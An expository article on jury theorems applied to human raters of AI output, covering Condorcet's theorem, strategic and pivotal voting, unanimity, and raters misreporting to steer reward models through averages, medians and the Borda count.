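# Strategic, inattentive and AI-assisted rating: when raters' answers are not sincere independent judgments

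## What jury theorems assume about the people who judge

A jury theorem is a mathematical result that gives conditions under which a group's majority vote is more likely to be right than one member alone. It also describes how the group's reliability grows as members join. The Marquis de Condorcet published the first one in 1785. Political theorists have since used it to argue for democracy, and people now apply the same reasoning in debates about artificial intelligence, because companies train chatbots partly on the judgments of large numbers of paid people.

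Raters compare or score a model's answers, or label data. The requester sets the task, pays for it, and accepts or rejects the raters' work. If most of a large group of raters prefer one answer to another, whether we can conclude that it is better depends on how the raters formed their opinions and whether they reported what they actually thought.

### Condorcet's theorem for a yes/no question

Take a question with two possible answers, one of them correct, such as whether a chatbot's reply contains a threat. An odd number n of raters vote and the majority's answer becomes the verdict. Suppose that each rater is right with the same probability p, and that one rater's mistake makes nobody else's more likely. The probability that the majority is right is then

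$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

Each term is the chance that exactly k of the n raters are right, and the sum runs over every k large enough to form a majority. With p = 0.7 and three raters, all three are right with probability 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 0.441 (three ways to choose the pair, each with probability 0.147). The majority is therefore right with probability 0.784. With five raters this probability rises to 0.837, and with eleven to 0.922.

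Going from three raters to five changes the majority verdict only if the first three split two to one and both new raters side with the minority. The new votes correct a wrong verdict with probability 3p³(1−p)² and overturn a right one with probability 3p²(1−p)³. The difference, 3p²(1−p)²(2p−1), is the gain in reliability, and it is positive exactly when p is above one half. At p = 0.7, reliability rises by 0.053, from 0.784 to 0.837. When p is above one half, each further pair of raters also raises reliability, which tends to 1 by the law of large numbers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* compares this to a group repeatedly tossing the same coin, biased towards the truth. Even at p = 0.55, a panel of 101 raters is right about 84% of the time.

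*Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists the original jury theorem's assumptions: voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, they act independently, and each picks exactly one of two options, with the majority deciding. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. For instance, the probability that the majority is right still approaches 1 as voters are added if they differ in ability but are good enough on average. Three conditions matter more for paid rating, and the third is missing from that list.

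### Competence, independence and sincerity

Competence is the probability p that a rater's own judgment is correct, and the theorem assumes it exceeds one half. Suppose three raters check whether a piece of code has a subtle bug. They work alone and report honestly, but the code looks fine to most readers and each rater is right only 40% of the time. Their majority is right with probability 0.352, and adding two more such raters lowers this to 0.317.

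Independence means that, once the true answer is fixed, one rater's error doesn't make another's more likely. Suppose three honest raters, each right 70% of the time, look up the answer on the same web page. They all give the same answer, so their majority is also right 70% of the time, and a majority of three hundred such raters would be no more accurate.

Keeping raters apart does not make their errors independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains that people who never influence one another can still make correlated errors, because they share evidence, concepts and working conditions. Raters of AI output see the same reply and often follow the same instructions, so some replies will mislead nearly everyone. Suppose each rater is right with probability 0.8 on five questions in six, and with probability 0.2 on the sixth, a trap. Average competence is still 0.7, but a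 majority of three raters is right with probability 0.764, compared with 0.784 if their errors were independent. Adding raters can never raise this above five sixths, or 0.833, because a large group is almost sure to be wrong on the traps. This is an instance of a more cautious jury theorem in the same entry, in which larger groups do better but never become infallible, because the circumstances of the question limit their accuracy.

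A sincere answer reports what the rater thinks best given only their own information. Sincerity can fail while the other two conditions hold. For example, three raters might judge whether replies break a rule against harassment, with each privately right 70% of the time, independently of the others. If two of them dislike the rule and answer "no breach" whatever they think, the majority verdict is always "no breach". If half the replies do break the rule, the majority is right only half the time, while any one of the raters answering honestly would be right 70% of the time.

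Sincere voting differs from informative voting, which means voting according to one's private signal regardless of prior belief. Suppose a rater expects one reply in twenty to be harmful, and reads harmful and harmless replies correctly 70% of the time. If a reply looks harmful to this rater, the chance that it is harmful is 0.05 × 0.7 divided by (0.05 × 0.7 + 0.95 × 0.3), or about 11%. The rater's sincere answer is therefore still "harmless", although the informative answer is "harmful". A thousand such raters voting sincerely would be right on 95% of replies but would never flag a harmful one. Modern versions of the theorem therefore usually require competence above one half for each possible truth separately, not just on average.

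Condorcet's result requires informative voting, meaning that each juror votes according to their own private information, but he did not state this assumption. Laslier and Weibull (2006), in *Commitee decisions*, call it an "unstated hypothesis" that looks harmless because all jurors want the same thing. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks showed in 1996 that it often fails even when jurors share a goal.

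### How rating work for AI is organised

Developers usually use ratings to shape a chatbot's behaviour through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne 2026) divides into four steps. First, raters rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where more than one rater has judged an output, the developer combines their rankings, for example by majority. Third, the developer uses the results to train a reward model, a separate model that can score any output, including ones no rater saw. Finally, the developer trains the chatbot to produce outputs that score highly.

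In its common form the reward model gives each reply x a number r(x). Training adjusts these numbers until

$$\frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)}+e^{r(B)}}$$

is close to the share of raters who preferred reply A to reply B. This matters for the jury argument. When only one rater sees a given pair there is no vote to count, and the pooling happens inside the reward model, across many similar pairs. Errors that different raters make at random tend to wash out there. Errors that they share end up in the score.

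Reporting in September 2026 on OpenAI's Project Lily describes the job in unusual detail. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reports that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real conversations between users and ChatGPT. A contractor picks a task from a dashboard and reads the user's prompt, sometimes with a summary of the user's past requests. The contractor then writes down what the user seems to want, and rates and critiques a set of ChatGPT's replies. The ratings run from one to seven, according to IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily*, and the internal materials steer ChatGPT towards fewer emojis, less flattery and more restrained language.

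Mercor organises this workforce for OpenAI through a recruitment firm called Crossing Hurdles, according to The Insider's Russian-language report *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*. One reviewer in North America reported pay above $50 an hour, well over the usual rate for content moderation. In the same reporting, as relayed in Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*, a reviewer described the work as "very rote", with guidelines that keep changing and often contradict themselves. These accounts don't suggest badly paid piecework, but the evidence is limited to leaked documents and a few people's accounts, and other projects may be different.

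Project Lily's reviewers give scores from one to seven rather than yes/no votes, but this is a minor obstacle to applying the jury theorem. The Stanford entry describes a result by Morreau for grades, in which the median grade becomes more reliable as graders join, provided that each grader's tendency to mark too high or too low is smaller than their chance of marking correctly. A more serious difficulty is that reviewers do not check facts beyond flagging obvious mistakes, so a "correct" rating is mostly one that fits the instruction guides. The theorem can still apply, but the majority rating then reflects the view of whoever wrote the guides.

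### The argument from epistemic democracy

Epistemic democracy is the view that voting deserves trust both because it is fair and because it tends to find the right answer. Goodin and Spiekermann's *An epistemic theory of democracy* is a book-length defence of this view, and it reinterprets independence and competence so that jury theorems cover more real cases. Democratic Audit's *Book Review* (2020) sums up the theorems' conditions as competence, independence and sincerity.

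Applying a jury theorem to AI ratings means assuming that there is a fact about whether a reply is harmful, or which of two replies is better, and that an ordinary rater gets it right more often than not. If both are true, the majority of many raters is very likely right, and a reward model that fits their ratings will mostly score replies correctly. Developers should then trust the ratings, even over their own opinion.

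Some developers have reasoned in roughly this way. Coyne quotes Anthropic's 2022 account of its training, in which the researchers let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, did not screen them for agreement, and hoped that the "wisdom of the crowd" would do as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset. By contrast, OpenAI's researchers wrote of InstructGPT, an early RLHF model, that "we are aligning to our preferences", and tended to reject candidates who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Coyne calls this the extension model, since raters extend the designers' judgment to new cases. In what he calls the evidence model, raters supply independent evidence. He finds Condorcet-style reasoning appropriate only for the evidence model, and there only for matters of fact. A majority vote doesn't suit the aim of learning how a community's views divide, because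 it discards the split.

Steingrüber and Baum (2025) raise two further difficulties in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*. The theorem works just as well for a panel of experts, so it gives no special reason to ask the public. It also assumes that moral questions have correct answers, which is hard to reconcile with the moral uncertainty that led people to propose a vote. According to MINT's *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov conclude that neither crowdsourcing nor RLHF gives enough reason to believe a model's answers where reasonable people disagree about morality. These objections are strongest for contested values and much weaker for questions such as whether a summary leaves out the main point, which make up a great deal of rating work.

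On such questions the argument needs competence, independence and sincerity, each for a different reason. Competence determines whether adding raters makes the majority more or less likely to be right. The case for using many judges depends most on independence, because without it a thousand raters who are each right with probability 0.7 may be no more accurate than one. Sincerity ensures that the answers the requester receives are what the raters think. It is easy to overlook. Steingrüber and Baum, for example, name independence and competence as the theorem's unrealistic assumptions and do not mention sincerity.

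There is also evidence that some ratings do not express a settled opinion. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed the most inconsistent raters from RLHF data, and the majority's verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. The majority can therefore depend heavily on which raters are included, though a flip does not show which verdict was right. The inconsistency also leaned in particular directions, so adding more raters of the same sort would not average it away.

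### Five ways raters depart from the assumptions

The p in Condorcet's formula is the accuracy of the answers that raters submit, which equals their competence only if they are sincere. A rater whose private judgment is good can therefore still damage the verdict. For each departure from sincere, independent judgment, it helps to ask whether it lowers the accuracy of submitted answers, makes raters' errors correlated, or does both.

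In strategic voting, a rater who wants the group to be right votes against their own best guess because of what the others' votes would imply. This lowers the rater's individual accuracy when both kinds of mistake are equally bad, since the sincere answer is then their best guess, though the group may still gain. The votes remain independent as long as nobody sees anyone else's. Raters may also misreport to steer the model, choosing answers that they think will make the chatbot behave as they want. This also lowers accuracy, and it breaks independence when several raters share the same aim.

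When raters paid by the task put in little effort, their competence falls towards one half, since a rater who does not read is guessing. Pure guesses are still independent, but if hurried raters use the same shortcut, such as choosing the longer reply, their errors also become correlated.

Raters who guess what the requester wants mainly lose independence, because they pick up the same hints from the same instructions. Their accuracy falls only where the requester is mistaken, and may rise elsewhere. Raters who hand the work to a chatbot also lose independence, because many of them may be passing on one system's answer. That answer could well be better than a tired rater's, so competence can rise while independence falls sharply.

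## Why honest voters may have reason not to vote sincerely

Raters may have reason to vote strategically even if they are diligent and honest and all want only for their panel to reach the right verdict. *Information Aggregation, Rationality, and the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 1996) showed that when voters share this goal, sincere voting by all of them is generally not a Nash equilibrium. If the others vote sincerely, a voter can make the group more likely to be right by sometimes voting against their own best guess.

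### The model

A group has to choose between A and B. The right choice depends on the state of the world, which nobody can observe directly. The voters share a prior belief about how likely each state is, and each voter also receives a private signal, a or b, which represents their own impression of the evidence. A voter gets signal a with probability q_A in state A, and signal b with probability q_B in state B. Given the state, the signals are independent, as Condorcet's argument requires. Everyone votes at once, without discussion, and the group chooses A if at least k members vote for it. With three voters and k = 2, this is simple majority rule.

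Voters can have different signals even when they know the same facts. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2002), in *Which Voting Rules Elicit Informative Voting?*, give the example of a panel of doctors who know the same patient's history and have all examined him, but judge an operation's chances of success differently. Raters who read the same chatbot reply are in much the same position.

An informative voter follows their signal, while a sincere voter weighs it against the prior and votes as if nobody else were voting. The two votes usually match unless the prior strongly favors one option. A rational voter casts whichever vote makes the group's verdict more likely to be right, given how the others vote. Austen-Smith and Banks found that sincere and rational voting can differ.

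### Why a rational voter reasons as if the others are tied

If the other two members of a three-person panel vote the same way, they decide the verdict whatever the third member does. The third vote matters only when the other two split, and economists then call it pivotal. A voter who wants the right verdict therefore only needs to work out which answer would be right if the others had split, even if the voter thinks a split is unlikely.

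A split between the other two voters is also evidence, because if they vote informatively, one of them received signal a and the other signal b. The voter cannot see the split, but can work out what it would imply and combine that with their own signal. Bidders for an oil field face a similar problem, known as the winner's curse. The highest bidder wins only if everyone else estimated less oil, so a careful bidder bids lower to allow for that.

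### A worked example

Three raters decide by majority vote whether a chatbot's summary of a long document is accurate (state A) or contains an error (state B). Half of all summaries are accurate. Each rater imagines an error in 10% of accurate summaries and misses the error in 40% of the others.

A rater who finds nothing wrong, judging alone, believes that the summary is accurate with probability

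$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = 0.69$$

and sincerely votes "accurate". A rater who thinks they have found an error believes that the summary is faulty with probability 0.6/(0.6 + 0.1), or 0.86, and sincerely votes "faulty".

Now suppose that the other two raters vote this way and split. They split on an accurate summary with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, and on a faulty one with probability 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. For the rater who found nothing wrong, the probability that the summary is accurate, given that their vote matters, is therefore

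$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.18}{0.9 \times 0.18 + 0.4 \times 0.48} = \frac{0.162}{0.354} = 0.46$$

This rater should vote "faulty" despite having found nothing wrong, because finding an error is much stronger evidence than finding nothing. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the summary is accurate by 0.9/0.4, or 2.25, while finding an error divides them by 0.6/0.1, or 6. When the other two raters split, one of them has found an error, and two findings of nothing (2.25 × 2.25, or about 5.1) do not quite outweigh it. A rater who has found an error has no reason to vote against their own finding, since a split raises their confidence that the summary is faulty to 94%.

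If all three raters vote sincerely, the panel correctly judges 97.2% of accurate summaries and 64.8% of faulty ones, or 81.0% overall. If one rater votes "faulty" every time, regardless of their own judgment, the panel calls a summary accurate only when both other raters do. It then correctly judges 81% of accurate summaries and 84% of faulty ones, which raises its overall accuracy to 82.5%.

This works only if the others don't do the same. If two raters always vote "faulty", the panel always reaches that verdict and is right half the time. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich warn more generally that strategic voting may beat informative voting only when a single member practises it, and that a group in which everyone does it may decide badly. Raters who never meet have no obvious way to agree on which of them should deviate.

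There is also an equilibrium in which all three raters behave alike. Each votes "faulty" after finding an error, and also does so at random 2.3% of the time after finding nothing wrong. At that rate, a pivotal rater who found nothing wrong believes the two states are equally likely, and so gains nothing by changing their vote. The panel's accuracy is then 0.8105, barely above 0.810, so rational but uncoordinated strategic voting hardly changes accuracy in this example.

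### Sincerity and the choice of voting rule

The problem in the example comes from majority rule, which gives votes of "accurate" and "faulty" equal weight. If the panel instead calls a summary accurate only when all three raters do, sincere voting gets 72.9% of accurate summaries and 93.6% of faulty ones right, or 83.25% overall. This is better than any of the results under majority rule.

| Rule for the verdict "accurate" | How the raters vote | Right on accurate summaries | Right on faulty summaries | Overall |
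|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two votes of three | All sincerely | 0.972 | 0.648 | 0.810 |
| Two votes of three | Two sincerely, one always "faulty" | 0.810 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Two votes of three | Each turns 2.3% of all-clears into "faulty" | 0.960 | 0.661 | 0.811 |
| Two votes of three | Two or three always "faulty" | 0 | 1 | 0.500 |
| All three votes | All sincerely | 0.729 | 0.936 | 0.833 |

Under the stricter rule, no rater has a reason to vote insincerely. A rater's vote matters only if the other two found nothing wrong. If the rater also found nothing wrong, the summary is accurate with probability 0.92, so "accurate" is the right vote. If the rater found an error, that probability falls to 0.46, so "faulty" is the right vote.

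The same thing happens in general. If k of n equally competent voters receive signal a, and π is the prior probability of state A, the odds in favour of A are

$$\text{odds}(k) = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\left(\frac{q_A}{1-q_B}\right)^{k}\left(\frac{1-q_A}{q_B}\right)^{n-k}$$

These odds rise with k. A designer who could count on informative votes, and who minded both kinds of mistake equally, would set the number of votes needed for A at the smallest k for which the odds exceed one. Under that rule, a voter is pivotal when exactly k − 1 others vote A. If the voter's signal is a, the total of a signals is k and the odds favour A; if it is b, the total stays at k − 1 and the odds favour B. The voter therefore does best to follow their signal. With any other threshold, one of these two steps fails. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain that Austen-Smith and Banks proved, for equally competent voters, that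 informative voting is rational if and only if the rule is the best one for informative votes.

This also means that rational voters sometimes reveal more than sincere ones. The raters described earlier expect one reply in twenty to be harmful and read replies correctly 70% of the time. Voting sincerely, they never flag anything and are right on 95% of replies. Suppose seven such raters vote, and the requester flags a reply only if at least six vote "harmful". A rater's vote then matters only if exactly five of the other six have voted "harmful". If the reply also looks harmful to this rater, the probability that it is harmful is 0.78. Voting "harmful" is therefore rational, even though the rater, judging alone, would think the reply is probably fine. If all seven vote according to how the reply looks to them, the panel catches 33% of harmful replies, wrongly flags 0.4% of harmless ones,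 and is right 96.3% of the time. A requester who wants that result would do better to ask raters how a reply looks to them than to ask for a final verdict.

Voters still have reason to vote sincerely under simple majority rule when the prior is even, the number of voters is odd, and signals are equally accurate in both states. If the other votes tie, the a and b signals behind them cancel exactly, leaving only the voter's own signal. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich explain that, under this symmetry, a voter is as likely to be pivotal in one state as in the other, so each can act as if the decision were theirs alone.

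Small differences in accuracy between the two states do little harm to small panels. Suppose signals are right 75% of the time in state A and 70% in state B. A voter's own signal for A multiplies the odds of A by 2.5, while each pair of opposing signals among the other voters multiplies them by (0.75 × 0.25)/(0.7 × 0.3), or 0.893. It takes nine such pairs to outweigh the voter's own signal, so sincere voting is an equilibrium for panels of up to 17 and fails from 19 onwards. In the summary example the factor per pair is 0.375, and a single pair is enough. As the electorate grows, any fixed difference in accuracy eventually outweighs the voter's signal, which is why economists often say that sincere voting is almost never an equilibrium in a large election.

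When voters differ in ability, informative voting can be rational even under a rule that is not the best one. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich imagine an expert who is always right and two other voters, with A and B equally likely to be correct. If the two others are each right 70% of the time, a majority of informative votes is right 91% of the time, and neither of them can raise this by changing only their own vote. But if one always votes A and the other always votes B, their votes cancel, the expert decides, and the panel is always right. A requester could get the same accuracy by counting only the expert's vote. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich also prove that if the rule weights raters optimally, informative voting is rational whatever their differences in ability. To use this result, a requester has to know how good each rater is.

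### Unanimity

Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer applied pivotal reasoning to criminal trials in *Convicting the Innocent* (1998). Many courts convict only if every juror agrees. The usual justification is that this protects innocent people, which is true if jurors vote informatively. Twelve jurors who each independently mistake an innocent defendant for a guilty one 30% of the time would all vote guilty in fewer than one in a million such trials.

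But a juror's vote decides the case only if the other eleven have all voted guilty. If they voted informatively, their eleven guilty signals would outweigh this juror's one innocent signal by about 4,800 to 1, and the juror should vote guilty as well. Yet if every juror always voted guilty, the other votes would carry no information, and a juror with an innocent signal would have reason to vote innocent after all. The equilibrium lies in between. Jurors with a guilty signal vote guilty, and jurors with an innocent signal vote guilty with probability s. For signals that are right 70% of the time in both states, an even prior, and equal concern about both mistakes,

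$$s = \frac{0.7-0.3R}{0.7R-0.3}, \qquad R = \left(\tfrac{7}{3}\right)^{1/(n-1)}$$

With three jurors s is 0.31, with six it is 0.65, and with twelve it is 0.82. The chance of convicting an innocent defendant rises from 14% to 19% to 21% across these jury sizes, and approaches 23% as the jury grows further. A jury of twelve convicts only 52% of the guilty and is right about 66% of the time overall, while a single juror would be right 70% of the time. If seven votes out of twelve were enough to convict, and jurors voted informatively, only 4% of innocent defendants would be convicted.

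Real jurors presumably mind convicting an innocent person more than acquitting a guilty one. If they convict only when at least 90% sure, a very large jury convicts 0.5% of the innocent, but it also acquits about 90% of the guilty. Feddersen and Pesendorfer show more generally that the chance of a wrong conviction doesn't shrink to zero under unanimity as the jury grows, but does under a rule that requires some smaller fixed share of the votes. A requester who removed a reply only if every rater flagged it would have the same problem, provided the raters knew the rule and reasoned about it.

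The conclusion depends on what happens when jurors disagree. Peter Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997) adds two features of real trials, mistrials and discussion among jurors. If disagreement causes a mistrial, a lone vote for innocence leads to a possible retrial instead of an acquittal. A vote also changes the outcome when the other eleven all vote innocent, so being pivotal no longer points only towards guilt. Coughlan gives general conditions under which sincere voting is a Nash equilibrium, and in that case unanimity makes fewer errors than any other voting rule.

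### Jury voting in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested whether people reason this way. They replaced guilt and innocence with two jars of coloured balls, one mostly red and the other mostly blue. Each subject privately saw one ball drawn from the jar in use, which indicated the correct jar 70% of the time, and then voted on which jar it was. Everyone in the group earned more if the group's decision was correct. They varied the group size (three or six), the voting rule (majority or unanimity), and whether the group took a straw poll before voting.

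Under unanimity without a straw poll, about 36% of subjects in groups of three and about 48% in groups of six voted for the jar that stood for guilt when their own ball pointed to innocence. Feddersen and Pesendorfer's theory predicts 31% and 65%, the values of s above. It correctly predicts an increase and comes close for groups of three, but subjects in groups of six followed their own signals more often than it predicts. The theory did worse on group verdicts. It predicts that groups of six will convict the innocent more often than groups of three, but in the experiment they did so less often.

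Subjects in that experiment knew exactly how accurate their signals were, unlike voters outside a laboratory. *Jury Voting without Objective Probability* (Li and Suzuki, 2015) compared voting under majority and unanimity rules without giving subjects any probabilities, and they still appeared to vote strategically. *Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* used a larger jury and a stricter standard of reasonable doubt than earlier experiments. Its subjects also voted strategically, but generally less than Feddersen and Pesendorfer predict.

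These experiments show that ordinary people can work out, at least roughly, what a tie would imply. They did so in small groups, under a rule the experimenter had explained, and most of them earned more if the group decided correctly. There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. *Sincere voting in an electorate with heterogeneous preferences* (2017) notes little empirical support for the theoretical finding that voters don't vote sincerely.

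### Does the jury theorem survive rational voters?

*Consequences of the Condorcet Jury Theorem for Beneficial Information Aggregation by Rational Agents* (McLennan, 1998) shows that if all the members of a group want only for the group to be right, the way of voting that makes the group most likely to be right is a Nash equilibrium. No member can make the group more likely to be right by changing only their own vote, since otherwise another way of voting would be more accurate. This equilibrium is at least as accurate as sincere voting, so wherever sincere voting makes a large group almost certain to be right, some equilibrium does too.

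In the summary example, three raters do best under majority rule when one of them always votes "faulty", which gives 0.825. As McLennan's argument implies, this is an equilibrium. The rater who always votes "faulty" would do worse by voting sincerely, and either of the others would do worse by ignoring their signal.

McLennan's result preserves the jury theorem's conclusion for people who share a goal, but it doesn't guarantee that they will find the good equilibrium. There are others, including one in which all three raters always vote "faulty", nobody is ever pivotal, and the panel is right half the time. Even the best equilibrium includes insincere votes, because one of the three raters votes "faulty" on every summary. A requester who took a two-to-one vote for "faulty" to mean that two people had found an error would therefore often be wrong.

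Acharya and Meirowitz (2014) defend sincere voting in *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*. They observe that in the standard model, a voter who imagines a tie among thousands of people learns a great deal about the state of the world but nothing about the other voters, because the model treats their behaviour as known. They find this odd, since people usually know little about what moves thousands of strangers, so they add voters with no stake in the choice and let everyone be unsure how many there are. The published version (Acharya and Meirowitz, 2017) describes these people as voters who have received no evidence for either side, and shows that their expected number can be arbitrarily small.

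Suppose that 1,001 voters have the signals of the summary example, except that there is a 1% chance that 95% of them have no evidence and vote "accurate" 49.2% of the time, more or less at random. If the other 1,000 voters tie, most of them almost certainly had no evidence, because informed voters would hardly ever split evenly. In that case a tie is equally likely whether the summary is accurate or faulty, since "accurate" draws on average 51.25% of the votes if it is accurate and 48.75% if it is faulty. The tie therefore gives no information about the summary, so a voter who found nothing wrong still puts the probability that it is accurate at 0.69 and votes sincerely. If everyone were known to have evidence, a tie would make the same voter practically certain that the summary was faulty.

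The published theorem requires a large enough electorate, and the example shows why. With the same numbers but only 101 voters, a tie among informed voters is not so improbable, and the voter should still vote "faulty". Acharya and Meirowitz present the tension between their intuition and the older theory as a problem about large elections, and note that many scholars find strategic voting plausible in juries and committees. Their argument therefore doesn't cover three or five raters judging the same reply.

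Changing the voting rule can restore sincerity too. Damiano, Li and Suen (2011), in a paper also called *Sincere Voting in Large Elections*, add recounts that impose a cost on every voter. A vote can then matter by breaking a tie or by making the result decisive enough to avoid a recount. In a large electorate, a designer can set the margins needed to avoid a recount so that a vote is far more likely to matter in the second way. Everyone then does best to vote with their own signal, and recounts are rare. This works only if the designer sets the margins precisely and the voters' prior is not too extreme.

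### What this means for paid raters

A rater can use pivotal reasoning only if they know how the requester combines the votes, and most paid raters don't. They seldom know how many other people will judge the same reply, or whether the requester takes a majority, requires unanimity, or discards replies on which raters disagree. The case for insincere voting in the summary example is so weak that a little doubt about the rule would remove it.

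Suppose a rater found nothing wrong with a summary and thinks that two other people are probably judging it under majority rule. Sincere voting is still the better choice if the rater sees more than about a 4% chance that the requester will instead require all three votes for "accurate". The gain from an insincere vote under majority rule is proportional to 0.192 − 0.162, or 0.030, while the loss under the stricter rule is proportional to 0.729 − 0.064, or 0.665. If the rater might instead be the only person judging the summary, the chance needed is about 6%. A single rater often judges a given pair in data for reward models, so for many raters that chance must be well above 6%. Laslier and Weibull deliberately produce a similar effect by adding an element of chance to majority rule, which makes informative voting an equilibrium.

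Raters also don't know how accurate the others are, or whether the others err more on faulty summaries than on accurate ones. Li and Suzuki's results suggest that people can manage without exact figures, but their subjects at least knew the voting rule. When a requester trains a reward model on the ratings, there may be no tie for a pivotal voter to concentrate on, at least not in the same form, because each rating shifts a score slightly whatever the other raters said.

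Most raters have little reason to do this calculation. Subjects in the jury experiments earned more when their group was right, but a rater paid by the hour or by the task usually earns the same whatever the panel decides, and rarely learns the decision. Even a rater who cares about accuracy would improve one verdict's accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points in the summary example, and only if nobody else on the panel also voted strategically. Judging a reply well also takes effort, and voters may not gather information that takes effort to get. For raters, this is likely to matter far more than strategic reasoning about ties.

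Austen-Smith and Banks's result is poor evidence that raters of AI output vote strategically, but it removes a reason for assuming that they are sincere. Even competent, independent raters who all want the right answer won't necessarily report what they think. Anyone who uses a jury theorem to defend majority ratings therefore needs evidence about how raters behave, or an aggregation rule that makes sincere answers rational.

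The result also does not predict how raters misreport in general. Pivotal reasoning predicts insincere votes for the answer that the voting rule makes too hard to reach, at a rate that depends on the number of voters. Raters who want the chatbot to share their politics, or who are hurrying to finish, will misreport in different ways. A requester could test for pivotal reasoning by telling one group of raters that a majority decides and another that the verdict must be unanimous, then comparing their answers on the same replies. If raters reason this way, the two groups will answer differently, as Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey's subjects did.

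## Raters who misreport to steer the model

Pivotal reasoning arises among people who share a goal, but raters may disagree about what a chatbot should do. If one wants it to discuss recreational drugs frankly and another wants it to refuse, each may give false answers to move the model toward the behaviour they prefer. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, whatever the others report. Many ways of turning ratings into a model's behaviour are not strategyproof.

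### Averages and medians

Suppose three raters score how frankly a chatbot should answer questions about drugs, from 0 (always refuse) to 10 (answer everything). Their sincere scores are 3, 4 and 6, and the developer will train the chatbot to match the average, 4.33. The rater who wants 6 can report 10 instead, which moves the average to 5.67, as close to 6 as the scale allows.

The other two can do the same. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Nash Equilibria under the Affine Mechanism* that if everyone wants the average as close as possible to their own target, and all the targets differ, at most one person reports a score between the ends of the scale in a Nash equilibrium. In the example, the raters end up reporting 0, 2 and 10, which average 4. The rater who wants 4 gets it, but only by reporting 2. If the sincere scores were 6, 7 and 9, the reports would be 0, 10 and 10. The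 average would be 6.67 instead of the sincere 7.33, and nobody would get their target.

With the median, a rater gains nothing from this kind of misreporting. The median of 3, 4 and 6 is 4, and it stays 4 if the last rater reports 10 or any other number above 4. A report below 4 moves it further from 6. For the same reason, the rater who wants 3 can't gain by misreporting either. Li and colleagues credit Hervé Moulin with proving in 1980 that, for people who like a result less the further it is from their target, the strategyproof rules are exactly the median and its generalisations. They say people still use the average because it gives a smaller squared error when reports are honest, gives extreme views some weight, and is easier to explain to the public.

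The median prevents exaggeration, but a group can still shift it by adding members. If the rater who wants 6 recruits two people who agree, the scores are 3, 4, 6, 6 and 6, and the median is 6. Majority votes have the same weakness. If 101 independent raters are each right 70% of the time, their majority is almost certainly right. If 20 of them instead always vote for one answer because they want the chatbot to give it, the majority is right about 93% of the time on questions where that answer is wrong. With 30 such raters, this falls to about 42%.

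### Comparisons between replies

Raters who only choose between two replies cannot exaggerate a score. If a majority decided each pair separately, a rater who wanted to influence the result would do best to vote for the reply they prefer. But a reward model gives every reply a single score, so a rater's choice between two replies also affects how those replies rank against others.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that standard preference learning ranks replies by a voting rule called the Borda count. A reply's Borda count is the average share of raters who prefer it to each of the alternatives:

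$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b} p(a,b)$$

Here m is the number of replies, and p(a,b) is the share of raters who choose a over b, with p(a,a) set to one half. The result holds because, apart from a small penalty that keeps the scores finite, training adjusts the scores until each reply's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Predicted wins rise with the score, so a reply with more actual wins must have a higher score.

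The Borda count rewards a tactic that voting theorists call burying, which means ranking a strong rival below options the voter thinks are worse. Suppose five raters compare three replies to a question about a disputed tax. Reply A sets out both sides, B argues for the tax, and C is muddled. Three raters prefer A to B and B to C. The other two prefer B to A and A to C, but they rank C above A in their answers.

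| | Honest answers | Two raters bury A |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer A to B | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prefer A to C | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Prefer B to C | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Total wins for A | 8 | 6 |
| Total wins for B | 7 | 7 |
| Total wins for C | 0 | 2 |

The false answers put B first, although most raters still choose A over each of the other replies. Fitting the reward model's formula to these answers gives scores of 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C. The model predicts that 58% of raters prefer B to A, but only 40% said so. If A's three supporters respond by ranking C above B, A returns to first place with six wins. C comes second with five, although all five raters privately think it is the worst.

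Raters may have sympathetic reasons to misreport. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are wealthy and would rather not read about grants for low-income students. Comparisons record which reply a student prefers but not how much it matters to them, so the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. A poorer student who badly needs the information has no honest way to express that in a single comparison, and could gain by marking down the competing replies in other comparisons.

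The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of replies drawn at random, and a reward model flexible enough to give any reply any score. What the developer does with the scores also matters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) shows that pooled RLHF can approach a strategyproof rule, assuming that people value replies by adding up weighted features, that raters answer without random error, and that the chatbot later faces the same mix of choices as the raters did. Training then has the same effect, on average, as picking a rater at random for each choice and doing what that rater would do. Lying doesn't help under such a rule, because a rater's answer matters only when it decides the choice.

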